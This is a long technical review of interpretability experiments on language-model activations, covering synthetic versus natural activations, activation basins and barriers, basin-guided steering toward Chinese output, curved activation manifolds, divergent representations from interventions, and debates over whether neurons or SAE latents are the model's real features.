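Training shapes a model's layers only through activations that occur on text, so the layers may respond differently to other vectors. A natural activation is one the model computes from text, and a synthetic activation is one researchers construct to imitate a natural one. Comparing the two shows how the model responds to a whole activation, not just a single direction.

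### Adding up SAE latents

If an activation is just a sum of a few features, and SAE latents are those features, then adding up a selection of latents should produce an activation that passes for a natural one. Giglemiani and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 small in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*. They took 1,000 base activations from short web texts, just before the second block, and pushed each one in a straight line towards a target. At some point during the push, the activation after the last layer usually changes abruptly. They recorded how far they had pushed when it was changing fastest.

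The targets included real activations from other texts, and random activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones. The synthetic targets were sums of latents. Each copied the number and strengths of the latents active in the base activation (about 21 on average) but used different latents:

- Random latents, with no constraint on the choice.
- Frequency-matched latents, where each replacement is active about as often as the original.
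- Structured latents, which also imitate the angles between latents. The strongest latent's replacement has a cosine similarity of about 0.42 to it, the average similarity between two real activations. Each weaker latent's replacement has the same similarity to the new strongest latent as the original had to the old one.

The table shows where the jumps occurred on average. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic measures how much each set of jumps differs from the set for real targets. It is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, so 0 means they are identical and 1 means they don't overlap.

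| Target | Push length at the jump | KS | Share of the way to the target | KS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 20.6 | – | 52% | – |
| Structured latents | 21.7 | 0.11 | 56% | 0.22 |
| Frequency-matched latents | 24.9 | 0.31 | 57% | 0.27 |
| Random latents | 25.7 | 0.39 | 55% | 0.19 |
| Random activation | 26.2 | 0.44 | 65% | 0.62 |

Structured sums behaved almost like real activations when measured by push length, while sums of random latents did little better than random activations. Giglemiani and colleagues concluded that a real activation is more than a "bag of SAE latents" and that the relations between the latents matter.

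The last two columns weaken this conclusion. A push of a given length covers more of the way to a nearby target than to a distant one. Structured targets are nearer to the base activation because their strongest latent supplies about half of total latent strength and points partly the same way as the original. When the researchers moved each activation toward its target in steps of 1% of the distance, sums of random latents came closest to real activations. Giglemiani and colleagues still describe random latents as the worst of the three in this setting, which their figures contradict. Another variant, which chose the strongest latent by frequency alone, did even better when pushes were measured as a share of the distance (0.17), but no better than frequency-matched sums when they were measured by length (0.31). This also suggests that distance explains much of the advantage of structured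 sums.

An experiment that also started from synthetic activations gives better evidence against the bag-of-latents view. The researchers pushed each starting activation towards a random one and noted when the final L2 distance passed a fixed threshold. Real activations had the widest plateaus. Frequency-matched sums had the narrowest, and structured sums had plateaus about as wide as those of random activations. SAE errors don't explain the gap between real and synthetic activations, because SAE reconstructions of real activations had plateaus too. A reconstruction is also a sum of latents, so the difference must lie in which latents occur together and at what strengths.

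### What the bag leaves out

This result is hard to reconcile with the theory of Hänni and colleagues if SAE latents are the features it describes. In their network, error correction works for any small set of active features, so a plateau should surround even an unusual combination. Either the latents aren't the units that GPT-2's later layers error-correct, or the correction depends on which features occur together.

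One reason to suspect the latents is that those active on the same token had an average cosine similarity of 0.29, while two random directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.04 in magnitude. Several latents may therefore partly describe the same content. Choosing latents independently would remove this similarity, even if the model's own features combined freely.

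Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, studied combinations that occur in text. They compared the latents active on a noun with and without an adjective before it, as in "This is a yellow shovel" and "This is a shovel". A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so if latents stood for separate properties, adding the adjective should leave the noun's old latents active and add some new ones. Instead, the noun typically lost 20% to 60% of its old latents. The main results come from Gemma 3 270M, but models with up to 27 billion parameters showed similar trends. SAEs that were wide enough passed a similar check on artificial data with known features, so SAEs can preserve such combinations in principle.

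Some of the loss may be legitimate. The noun no longer comes straight after "a", so a latent for words that follow an article should switch off. In the middle layers, about 60% of the lost latents had also been active at an earlier layer, so the model may already have used them. Even so, a list of active latents is hard to treat as a list of independent properties.

### Following an activation around a circle

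Finlayson and colleagues (October 2026) made synthetic activations without an SAE. They studied Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B, and imitated natural activations in three ways:

- A norm-matched activation points in a random direction. Its length comes from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance as the lengths of natural activations.
- A shuffled activation takes each of its entries from a randomly chosen natural activation. Shuffling (1, 5), (2, 7) and (3, 9) might give (1, 9), (2, 5) and (3, 7). Each entry keeps its mean and spread, but the entries no longer vary together.
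- A Gaussian activation comes from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as natural activations, so its entries do vary together.

They then rotated each activation x through a full circle and ran the resulting points through one or more layers. At each angle, they measured norm growth, which is the length of the output divided by the length of the input, and speed, which is how fast the output moves as the angle changes. Speed shows where the layers stretch or compress the circle. For example, rotating an activation of length 10 by 0.01 radians (about 0.6°) moves it by 0.1. If the output moves by 0.3, the layers have stretched that part of the circle threefold.

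*Activation plateaus* had traced the flattening in GPT-2 Large to MLP blocks, so Finlayson and colleagues removed the preceding text in some experiments. This left almost no information for attention to bring in from earlier tokens.

### Natural activations grow and synthetic ones often shrink

Norm growth was modest near a natural activation at most layers, and much higher further around the circle. Norm-matched activations didn't lie in such a dip in norm growth. Shuffled and Gaussian activations did, but they mostly lacked the small peak within the dip where natural activations often sat.

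The growth at 0° was therefore often enough to tell natural activations from synthetic ones. Finlayson and colleagues measured this with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here is the probability that a randomly chosen natural activation grows more than a randomly chosen synthetic one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. For natural against Gaussian activations, the AUROC at the best layer was 0.965 in Qwen, 0.983 in Llama and 0.997 in OLMo.

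Choosing the best of 13 to 15 layers raises the score slightly, but the median layer still scored 0.83 in Qwen, 0.90 in Llama and 0.93 in OLMo. Shuffled activations were usually easier to detect, with a best-layer score of at least 0.99 in every model.

At many layers, the synthetic activations became shorter, which would rarely happen by chance. If a layer adds a vector c to x, the squared length of the result is

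‖x‖² + 2x · c + ‖c‖²

An unrelated c is almost at right angles to x, so the middle term is close to zero and adding c makes the activation longer. The activation gets shorter only if c points far enough against x. If x has length 10 and c has length 3, their cosine similarity must be below −0.15.

Shrinking differs from the opposition that Patrawala and colleagues found between neighbouring layers. One layer can partly reverse what the previous layer added while the residual stream grows, as it generally does on natural text. In the synthetic activations, layers opposed the activation as a whole.

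#### Drifting towards natural behaviour

Finlayson and colleagues also inserted synthetic activations at different layers and followed them through the rest of the model. The norm growth of these activations gradually approached that of natural ones. In Llama, a norm-matched activation moved into a dip in norm growth almost immediately, and a shuffled one eventually reached a small peak like those of natural activations. The researchers interpret this as error correction that moves synthetic activations into more natural regions.

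Dilution could cause part of this drift. Suppose an inserted activation has length 10, and each layer adds a vector of length 3 at right angles to everything already there. After 12 layers, the additions have a combined length of 3√12 ≈ 10.4, so more than half of the squared length comes from the model's own layers. The activation would look more natural even if no layer had removed anything. The early shrinking is better evidence of removal, since dilution can't make an activation shorter.

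Agreement at the end of the model means little, because norm growth there barely separated even freshly made Gaussian activations from natural ones. At the last layer listed for each model, the AUROC was 0.56 for Llama and 0.48 for Qwen.

A synthetic activation also has no correct version to return to, so even if it moves into a natural region, we can't say that the model has recovered any particular features from it.

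### Barriers between natural activations

Speed around a single activation was less informative, because after one layer natural and synthetic activations had similar speed profiles, with low speed near the activation. The GPT-2 results may differ because Giglemiani and colleagues measured the response at the end of the model, after more layers.

Finlayson and colleagues found a difference between natural and synthetic activations by drawing a circle through two activations and following it through several layers, such as layers 16 to 19 in Llama. Along the arc between two natural activations, the output changed slowly near each one and quickly in between. The slow stretches are basins, where the layers move nearby points closer together, and the fast stretch is a barrier. Two Gaussian or two shuffled activations usually shared one basin.

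To check this, the researchers measured the height of the barrier for 128 new pairs of natural activations, counting it as zero if both activations were in the same basin. The table shows how well the height separated natural pairs from synthetic ones.

| Model | AUROC against Gaussian pairs | AUROC against shuffled pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.938 | 0.986 |
| Llama | 0.963 | 0.980 |
| OLMo | 0.984 | 0.996 |

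All three kinds of activations have the same mean, and the average dot product of two independent activations depends only on their mean. The synthetic pairs were therefore not closer together on average, which would have left less room for a barrier. The covariance can't explain the barriers either, because the Gaussian activations have the same covariance as the natural ones.

Noise gates could explain the result. A Gaussian activation probably contains weak traces of many features and few strong ones. If gates removed the weak traces, two Gaussian activations would end up in much the same state, while two natural activations would keep their different strong features. But a model that had learned to recognise clusters of common activations could produce the same barriers without gating individual features.

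#### A harder imitation

A normal distribution can't reproduce clusters or rare combinations, so a better imitation of natural activations might pass these tests. For *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion model, the kind of network used in image generators, on a billion natural activations. The model turns random noise into a new activation in small steps. They describe its samples for Llama 8B as almost indistinguishable from real activations.

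They based this on the two directions of highest variance and on the Fréchet distance, which was 5.93 for the samples and 2.60 between two sets of real activations. But the Fréchet distance compares only the means and covariances of two sets. The Gaussian activations of Finlayson and colleagues match both by design, so they should score well too, although the model's layers respond to them quite differently than to real activations. Norm growth and barriers would be a stricter test of the diffusion samples. If the samples passed, this would show that a network trained only on activations can learn whatever these tests detect.

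### Basins for refusal and for languages

Finlayson and colleagues next looked for basins along contrastive directions. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, many of the token activations in an answer to "Why is the sky blue?" had a second, shallow basin in the refusal direction. For a harmful request that the model refused, the activations often lay in a deep basin on the refusal side, with a shallow one on the other side. When the researchers moved only the first token's activation in the harmless answer into the refusal basin, the model refused to answer, and most of the later activations also lay on the refusal side.

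This demonstration can't show that the basin held the model in a refusing state. Once the text contains the first words of a refusal, the model tends to continue the refusal, and later activations reflect that text. The researchers also didn't report whether an equally long push that missed the basin would have failed.

For languages, they averaged Llama 3.1 8B's layer-16 activations over Wikipedia articles in English, Chinese and Greek, and used the differences between the averages as directions. A two-dimensional map along the Chinese and Greek directions showed three basins, one for each language's activations. The English basin was the largest. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) also suggests that English is special, since steering towards English depended least on the choice of layer.

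These directions may include the content of the texts as well as their language. *ReCoVeR the Target Language* (2025) points out that the average activation for a language mixes the two. If the texts are translations of one another, the shared content cancels when one average is subtracted from another. English and Chinese Wikipedia cover subjects in different proportions, so the difference between their averages may include some content. But it can't be mainly content, because pushing English activations along it often makes the model write Chinese.

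### Steering into a basin

If steering works by moving an activation from one basin to another, then a push could fail because it stops short of the target basin or overshoots it. The right strength would also vary from token to token. Finlayson and colleagues tested this by choosing the strength separately for each activation:

1. Find the basin that contains the activation.
2. Look along the English-to-Chinese direction for other points of minimum speed, up to a maximum push.
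3. Move the activation to the lowest of these minima.
4. If there is none, but there is one in the opposite direction, leave the activation alone. The output is often already Chinese in such cases.
5. If there is no other minimum in either direction, which happened less than 0.5% of the time, use a fixed strength.

They compared this method with two fixed strengths. One was the difference between the Chinese and English averages, and the other was tuned on 1,000 activations from English Wikipedia. They also ran an "oracle" that tried many strengths on each test token and kept the best, to show how well any choice of strength could do. Each test set had 10,000 tokens, from either Wikipedia or other web text. The table gives the share of most likely next tokens that were Chinese and the share that were clearly not Chinese. The rest, such as punctuation, belonged to no particular language.

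| Strength | Wikipedia: non-Chinese | Wikipedia: Chinese | Other text: non-Chinese | Other text: Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, untuned | 17.16% | 59.23% | 18.74% | 58.61% |
| Fixed, tuned | 11.18% | 68.07% | 8.18% | 74.81% |
| Chosen by basin | 10.55% | 69.10% | 6.61% | 77.94% |
| Oracle | 4.43% | 79.13% | 3.92% | 82.36% |

On the other web text, which wasn't used for tuning, choosing the strength by basin reduced non-Chinese output from 8.18% to 6.61% and raised Chinese output from 74.81% to 77.94%. These differences are statistically significant but small compared with the effect of tuning a fixed strength. The basin method closed about 40% of the remaining gap to the oracle on this text but only about 9% on Wikipedia. The oracle still performs much better, so the speed minimum often isn't the best place to put the activation.

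#### Do the basins cause the improvement?

Finlayson and colleagues conclude that basins play an active role in the model's computation. Their experiment moves an activation but leaves the basins as they are. It shows that a basin's position helps predict which push will work. This could be simply because the basin lies where the output is stably Chinese. Janiak and colleagues had already found that stable regions tend to match stable predictions.

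The comparison also changes more than one thing at once. The basin method adapts the push to each activation and skips some activations, while both baselines use the same push everywhere. Skipping activations could improve the results even if the exact position of the target basin didn't matter.

A simpler adaptive method, from *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026), would be a useful control. It pushes each activation until its projection onto the steering direction reaches a chosen value, without using basins. If the target is 8, an activation at 1 moves by 7 and an activation at 5 moves by 3. In tests on behaviours such as sycophancy, mostly in Llama 2 7B Chat, the method steered about as well as a fixed push. So adapting the strength doesn't automatically help, which makes it somewhat more plausible that the basins matter.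 But those tests used another model and other behaviours, and nobody has compared the two adaptive methods on the language task.

Researchers could test the basins themselves by removing the barrier while keeping the activation where it is. For example, they could freeze the MLP outputs in layers 16 to 19 at their average along the path, as Shinkle and Heimersheim did in GPT-2 Large. If a steered activation then no longer led to clearly Chinese output, and freezing other layers disrupted that output less, this would be evidence that the basin helps cause it.

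Luo and colleagues found separate evidence that returning an activation to a more typical state helps. They steered Llama 8B along 500 SAE directions, added noise to the steered activations, and used their diffusion model to turn them into more natural ones. This made the text more fluent at the same strength of the intended concept. The method doesn't require locating any basin, and the result suggests that some steering fails because the activation no longer resembles those the model normally computes.

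### A feature or a familiar state

Finlayson and colleagues found barriers even between randomly paired natural activations, so a basin around an activation doesn't identify a feature. The second basin on the path from English to Chinese could appear without a single "Chinese" feature, as could the broken plateaus in the earlier English-to-Mandarin experiment.

Some researchers start by dividing activation space into regions. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) represents each activation by its region and its offset within that region. In *stefanhex's shortform*, a series of forum notes, Heimersheim grouped the activations of Pythia-70M into thousands of clusters. The nearest cluster centre accounted for 72–87% of the variance, while SAEs often exceed 90%. He also got tentative figures of 70–85% for random data, so the result may provide little information about language models. Neither method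 tests what later layers do with these regions, but researchers could check whether barriers separate the regions.

A model with a separate gate for each feature would handle combinations differently from one that only recognised familiar states. If a model had separate gates for 20 yes/no features, 20 thresholds could handle about a million combinations, including many that never occurred in training. The push needed to switch one feature on would also depend little on the others. A model that only recognised familiar states would need a separate basin for each combination, and would have none for unfamiliar combinations.

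The language map fits the familiar-states explanation better than it fits independent gates. Independent gates for Chinese and Greek would create barriers in the shape of a cross, dividing the map into four parts: neither language, Chinese only, Greek only, and both. Finlayson and colleagues found only three basins, with barriers in the shape of a T. But languages are a poor test case, because a token rarely belongs to two of them, and a model could have a feature for each language and still suppress all but the strongest.

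Concepts that combine freely, such as language and sentiment, would make a better test. Researchers could measure how far they have to push a cheerful English activation to reach the Chinese basin, then repeat the measurement with a gloomy one. If the distance stayed the same across many properties like sentiment, including in unusual combinations, that would be good evidence of a language feature.

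## Rival explanations and the limits of what perturbation can show

A superellipse exponent above 2 shows that a model responds more readily to certain directions than to their mixtures. Calling those directions natural features also assumes that they are special wherever the activation starts, that the model treats each of them separately, and that it does so on ordinary text as well as on perturbed activations. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* names two alternative explanations, a curved surface of activations and a general robustness learned in training, but tests neither.

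### A curved surface instead of fixed directions

Real activations may fill only a thin, curved surface in activation space, called a manifold. Like the surface of a ball, it looks flat up close but bends over longer distances. Later layers might move any activation that strays from the surface back to a nearby point on it. Small random pushes would then disappear, because activation space has thousands of dimensions and the surface has only a few, so nearly all of a random push leads off the surface. This could happen even if no direction kept the same meaning everywhere.

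*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) gives good evidence that some concepts lie on curves. The researchers asked a model questions such as "What is four days after Monday?" and fitted a surface to its activations for the weekdays. When they moved an activation along this surface, the model's answers shifted steadily from Monday through Tuesday and Wednesday to Thursday, whereas moving it in a straight line made the probability jump between days that aren't neighbours. They also chose a gradual path through the answers and searched for activations that would produce it. The path of these activations nearly coincided with the fitted surface, so the surface is unlikely to be an artefact of the fit.

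In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) measured curvature by dividing the shortest distance between two points along the surface by the straight-line distance between them. The ratio is 1 on a flat surface and about 1.57 for opposite points on a circle. They found substantial distortion that varied by concept, so fixed directions may describe some concepts well and others badly.

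A curved surface can produce what looks like a threshold. Suppose the seven weekdays are evenly spaced on a circle, and later layers move every activation to the nearest point on that circle. On the straight line from Monday to Thursday, Monday is the nearest day for the first 36% of the way, Tuesday and Wednesday for 14% each, and Thursday for the last 36%. Along the circle, Monday and Thursday would take up 17% each, and Tuesday and Wednesday 33% each. The response along the straight line therefore changes slowly at first, quickly in the middle and slowly at the end, although this model has no threshold. Rotating the activation doesn't prevent this, because rotation keeps it at a constant distance from the origin, which may not be the centre of the weekday circle.

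The two explanations predict different results for very small pushes. If later layers return activations to a surface, a push along the surface should persist at any size, whereas if they gate features separately, even a push along a feature should disappear when it is small enough. Researchers could push a Monday activation slightly towards Tuesday along the curve, then by the same amount off the curve, and compare the late-layer responses. The steady shift between weekdays fits a surface better than seven sharp gates, but soft gates could also produce it.

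A smooth surface is nearly flat close to any one base activation. If later layers keep only the part of a push that lies along this flat patch, the response depends only on the length of that part. In the pair test, that would give an exponent of about 2 for every kind of direction, including contrastive ones. The results don't fit this simplest kind of surface. A strongly curved surface still might fit, because rotations large enough to break a plateau can reach well beyond the flat patch.

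An explanation based on surfaces can be compatible with one based on features. In a forum note posted as stefanhex, Heimersheim describes activation space under superposition as "spiky". If every activation is a sum of a few features, the possible activations form many flat pieces. In his toy example with eight features in three dimensions, two active at a time, the pieces are planes. Returning a stray activation to the nearest plane would be the same as feature-specific error correction.

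The main rival explanation is a curved surface whose special directions change from place to place. Researchers could test for this by searching for the most sensitive directions around each of many base activations. The searches should repeatedly find the same directions if features are fixed, but directions that rotate gradually as the base activation moves if they are tied to a curved surface. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that the exponents stayed above 2 for base activations from English text, Chinese text and code, which favours fixed directions. But they chose the directions in advance and took medians over 30 base activations, so they could have missed better directions at individual activations.

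The evidence that later layers return activations to a surface is weaker than the evidence that the surface is curved. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) describes experiments in which a small Llama model read numbers drawn from a normal distribution and predicted the next one. The researchers tried to raise the mean of its predictions from 300 to 500 while keeping their standard deviation at 100. Moving the activations along the curve worked, but pushing them in a straight line also made the predictions much more spread out. Later layers therefore hadn't corrected the departure from the curve, but few layers remained to do so because the push came near the end of the model.

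*Why Steering Works* (2026) models steering by assuming that outputs get worse as a push moves an activation further from its usual region. The model leaves the shape of that region open by design, so it can't distinguish a curved surface from a set of feature directions.

### Robustness learned in training

Training might also produce plateaus without any mechanism for features, as Chan argued about GPT-2. In the simplest version of this explanation, the model tolerates any disturbance below a certain size. That version would give exponents of 2, so the results for contrastive directions and SAE latents count against it.

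Another version can reproduce the high exponents. Suppose a model has learned three familiar states, at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and responds to every activation as it would to the nearest one. Starting from (0, 0), a push along either axis changes the response at a length of 0.5. A push along an even mixture of the two changes it only at (0.5, 0.5), a length of 0.71, which is 41% longer, as with two independent gates. Random directions don't point towards any particular state, so mixtures of them should behave much like the originals and give an exponent near 2.

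This explanation could therefore account for both the candidates and the controls. Although it isn't ruled out, it is a little less convincing for the main experiment, because the base activations came from unrelated web text and a push towards "poverty" need not have led to any familiar state.

As with the basins for languages, testing unfamiliar combinations of properties would help distinguish the two explanations. Researchers could train small models on artificial text that leaves out a few combinations, then check whether the omitted combinations still have clear boundaries around them. They should if each feature has its own gate.

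Researchers could also vary how many features share the network's dimensions. Feature-specific error correction removes interference, so it should matter less in a network wide enough to give every feature its own dimension, while general robustness should remain. In the toy networks that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested, the exponent rose with the number of features per neuron. But those networks had noise gates by design, so the comparison needs networks that could have learned to work without them.

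### States that the model never reaches

Even if a model responds separately to each direction, the response might involve computations that never happen on ordinary text. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) study activations that an intervention creates but the model doesn't produce on its own, which they call divergent representations.

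Such activations are hard to avoid. Suppose the natural activations for some class fill a disc of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from the centre. Grant and colleagues prove that exhaustively patching coordinates produces such points for every shape except a box aligned with the axes. They also tested three methods in practice: adding a mean difference, replacing activations with SAE reconstructions, and swapping learned subspaces between inputs. With each method, the altered activations differed more from natural ones than natural activations differed from each other.

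#### Harmless and harmful divergence

Divergence can be harmless. If the next operation multiplies an activation h by a matrix W, and Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh, so adding v has no effect on the result, however unusual h + v may be. Grant and colleagues extend this to any later computation whose output stays the same. For example, if a network uses only the sign of some variable, replacing a value of 5 with 2 could create a combination of values that never occurs on text and still leave the output unchanged.

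Whether divergence is harmless depends on the claim being tested. A vector that leaves the final output unchanged may still change what the layers in between compute. This matters for plateau experiments, which are meant to show what those layers do. A flat output curve doesn't establish that the model processed the perturbed activation in its usual way.

The harmful cases involve what Grant and colleagues call hidden pathways, parts of a network that are inactive on natural inputs in a given context but affect the output after an intervention. Their example is a small network with three ReLU neurons, whose outputs add up to a score. A positive score means class A. Each class has two natural activations:

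| Activation | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, case 1: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A, case 2: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, case 1: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, case 2: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, case 1, plus mean difference | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Class B, case 2, plus mean difference | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

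The mean difference between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it turns both class-B activations into class A, which appears to confirm that the model uses this direction. But for the first activation, it works only through neuron 3, which never fires on a natural input of either class.

Contrastive directions are also mean differences, so the plateau between English and Mandarin could break because the intervention activates neurons that are inactive on both languages. Grant and colleagues suggest checking which ReLU neurons an intervention switches on. In a plateau experiment, one could record which neurons change most at the angle where the plateau breaks, and check whether they ever take such values on real text in either language.

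Hidden pathways can also have delayed effects. Grant and colleagues add a context value and a third class, C, to the same network. After the mean difference activates neuron 3, the network still outputs class A when the context value is below 0.75, but switches to C above that. With the unperturbed class-B input, it switches to C only above 1.25. An experimenter who tested only low context values would miss the change. Most plateau experiments have the same weakness because they measure one prediction after a short text.

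#### Keeping interventions natural

As a remedy, Grant and colleagues add a term to the training of methods that learn which subspace to swap. For each swap, they average natural activations that have the variable values the altered activation should have. The term penalises differences in position or angle between the altered activation and this average. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small weight on this term reduced divergence without reducing the accuracy of the swaps.

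Grant and colleagues trained with a version of the new term alone on artificial data with ten classes. Divergence along the relevant dimensions fell from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy remained above 99%. The learned subspaces also transferred better to classes held out of training. They regard the method as a first step, since it reduces all divergence because they have no reliable way to tell which cases are harmful.

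An average of natural activations isn't always natural either. In the small network above, the average of the two class-A activations is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which gives a score of 0, so the network doesn't classify it as class A. Grant and colleagues also propose moving altered activations to the nearest mixture of natural ones, and in this example both altered activations end up at that average. This removes the effect on the class in both cases, even though the second effect came from neuron 1, which is active on ordinary class-A inputs. The disappearance of an effect after this correction therefore doesn't prove that the effect came from a hidden pathway.

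Perturbation tests have to disturb an activation to find out whether the model repairs it, but they could use more natural disturbances. Researchers could collect pairs of real activations that differ mainly along a candidate direction, by various amounts, and check whether small differences fade while large ones persist. This would give researchers less experimental control, but neither activation in a pair would be artificial.

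### What if neurons already have separate jobs?

The theoretical case for error correction starts from superposition, but several studies from 2026 suggest that computation in MLP blocks is less distributed across neurons than many researchers assumed. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a model's computation can be described about as sparsely with neurons as with SAE latents.

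Cammarata makes the boldest claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay the interpretability company Goodfire published in October 2026. The essay treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Many apparent mixtures turned out to be extensions of one idea. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself".

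Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1, an image model that had provided early evidence for superposition. With later improvements to the architecture, 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret, without a larger model or more data. Smaller versions had neurons for broader concepts, such as cars in general, and did not combine unrelated concepts in a single neuron.

Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on how many weak activations one includes and what counts as one job. A commenter on stefanhex's page questions the distinction between one job and several, since a neuron that responds to both cat faces and car fronts may be responding to a single category, things with two circles above a line, rather than mixing two concepts.

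A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), avoids part of this problem by measuring how much each activation matters. The experiment used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLP networks (the experts). Setting the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations to zero on each pass raised the prediction loss by only 2.9%.

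inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same 2.9% rise in 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the number per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. These numbers don't show that the neurons mix concepts. They do show that a sparse account of a large model may still involve a very large number of neurons.

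Removing weak activations without hurting a model's performance does not show that superposition is absent. If weak activations are mostly interference, a model that uses superposition and corrects errors should also do well without them.

#### What neurons write

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looks at what a neuron adds to the output as well as what makes it fire. A neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector to the residual stream. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the token "John" in response to two unrelated prompts, one about a password cracker called John the Ripper and the other asking who wrote the fourth Gospel.

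Shone and Dunlap interpreted these vectors with the J-lens and tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. A neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

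This challenges the construction of Hänni and colleagues, in which each neuron is used for a random set of features. Such a neuron would write along many unrelated directions whenever it fired. But the challenge depends on the J-lens being reliable, and J-lens directions failed the pair test in Qwen3.6-27B. The lens may miss part of what a neuron writes, or the pair test may miss real features.

#### What would remain of the argument

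Even if every neuron responded to only one concept, the residual stream could still have superposition. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes a neuron that responds to unrelated concepts from superposition, which is one possible explanation for it. If a model has 30 layers of 16,000 neurons each and a residual stream with 4,000 dimensions, the output vectors of its 480,000 neurons cannot all be orthogonal.

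Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects compression in the residual stream, where the need for it is greater, but not in the neurons, because superposition everywhere would cause too much noise. On this view, correcting the resulting errors is probably not worthwhile.

Heimersheim, writing as stefanhex, disagrees about memorised facts. He argues that completing "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" requires something like an AND of "Michael", "Jordan" and "sport". A model that knows more such facts than it has neurons would have to compute them in superposition. The finding that related neurons recall a fact together doesn't settle this, because one neuron could contribute to many related facts.

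If neurons have separate functions, error correction becomes simpler. Each neuron's own threshold can filter out weak inputs, so the model needs neither shared gates nor layers that only correct errors. Plateaus would still occur, and pushes along the directions that neurons read would still break them sooner than pushes along mixtures of those directions. But plateaus and high exponents would no longer be evidence for computation in superposition.

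Under this simpler mechanism, a neuron doesn't respond to a small push, so the push stays in the residual stream, whereas error correction as Hänni and colleagues describe it removes the push. Measuring how much of the push remains along its original direction would help distinguish the two mechanisms. Patrawala and colleagues found opposition between neighbouring layers, which suggests that some models do actively remove signals.

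Neurons could also supply better candidates for the pair test. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap report that neuron output vectors steer models about as well as trained methods. These vectors come directly from the weights, so they don't depend on a choice of prompts or on an SAE. If neurons are the model's own units, pairs of the directions they read should have higher exponents than pairs of contrastive directions.

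### Models, layers and features that remain untested

No one has a list of a real language model's true features, so researchers can check a perturbation test only against toy networks, planted behaviours and candidate directions from other methods.

The pair test has also covered a narrow range of models and settings. Its six main models have between 1.7 and 9 billion parameters, and none is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a small push could make the router choose different experts and the output jump even without a noise gate. Heimersheim, again writing as stefanhex, argues that methods based on a model's mathematical structure probably won't suddenly fail as models grow. That is a reason to try them on larger models, but the J-lens experiment on a model with 27 billion parameters is only a small start.

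Most of the measurements begin at layer 2, on the last token of a five-token text. The checks at other layers and token positions used contrastive directions in one model, Gemma 2-9B. A feature that the model first computes in a late layer may have no direction at layer 2, and a feature that depends on a long document won't appear in five tokens.

The pair test largely left out rare features, since it used contrastive directions for common concepts and only the most active SAE latents. A feature that matters only in chemistry, for example, might have no effect when the base activation comes from a sports report. Even among the directions tested in Gemma, the KL response varied by a factor of up to about 70. Testing rare features would require base activations from texts where those features are relevant.

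Continuous features don't fit the proposed mark of a natural feature, which is that the model suppresses small pushes. A gate that does this suits a property that is either present or absent. If a model represents an expected value of 300, a change to 310 may be small but meaningful, and later layers should preserve it. A test that looks for suppression would reject this feature because the model correctly preserves the change.

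Some features also need more than one direction. The weekdays might occupy a circle in a plane, with no single direction for "day of the week". If later layers respond to the total size of a push within that plane, a mixture of two directions in it has as much effect as either direction alone. The pair test would then give an exponent of 2 and miss the feature. Mixtures of a weekday direction with an unrelated one, such as gender, could still give an exponent above 2. Researchers could look for groups of directions whose mixtures give exponents close to 2 within a group and higher between groups.
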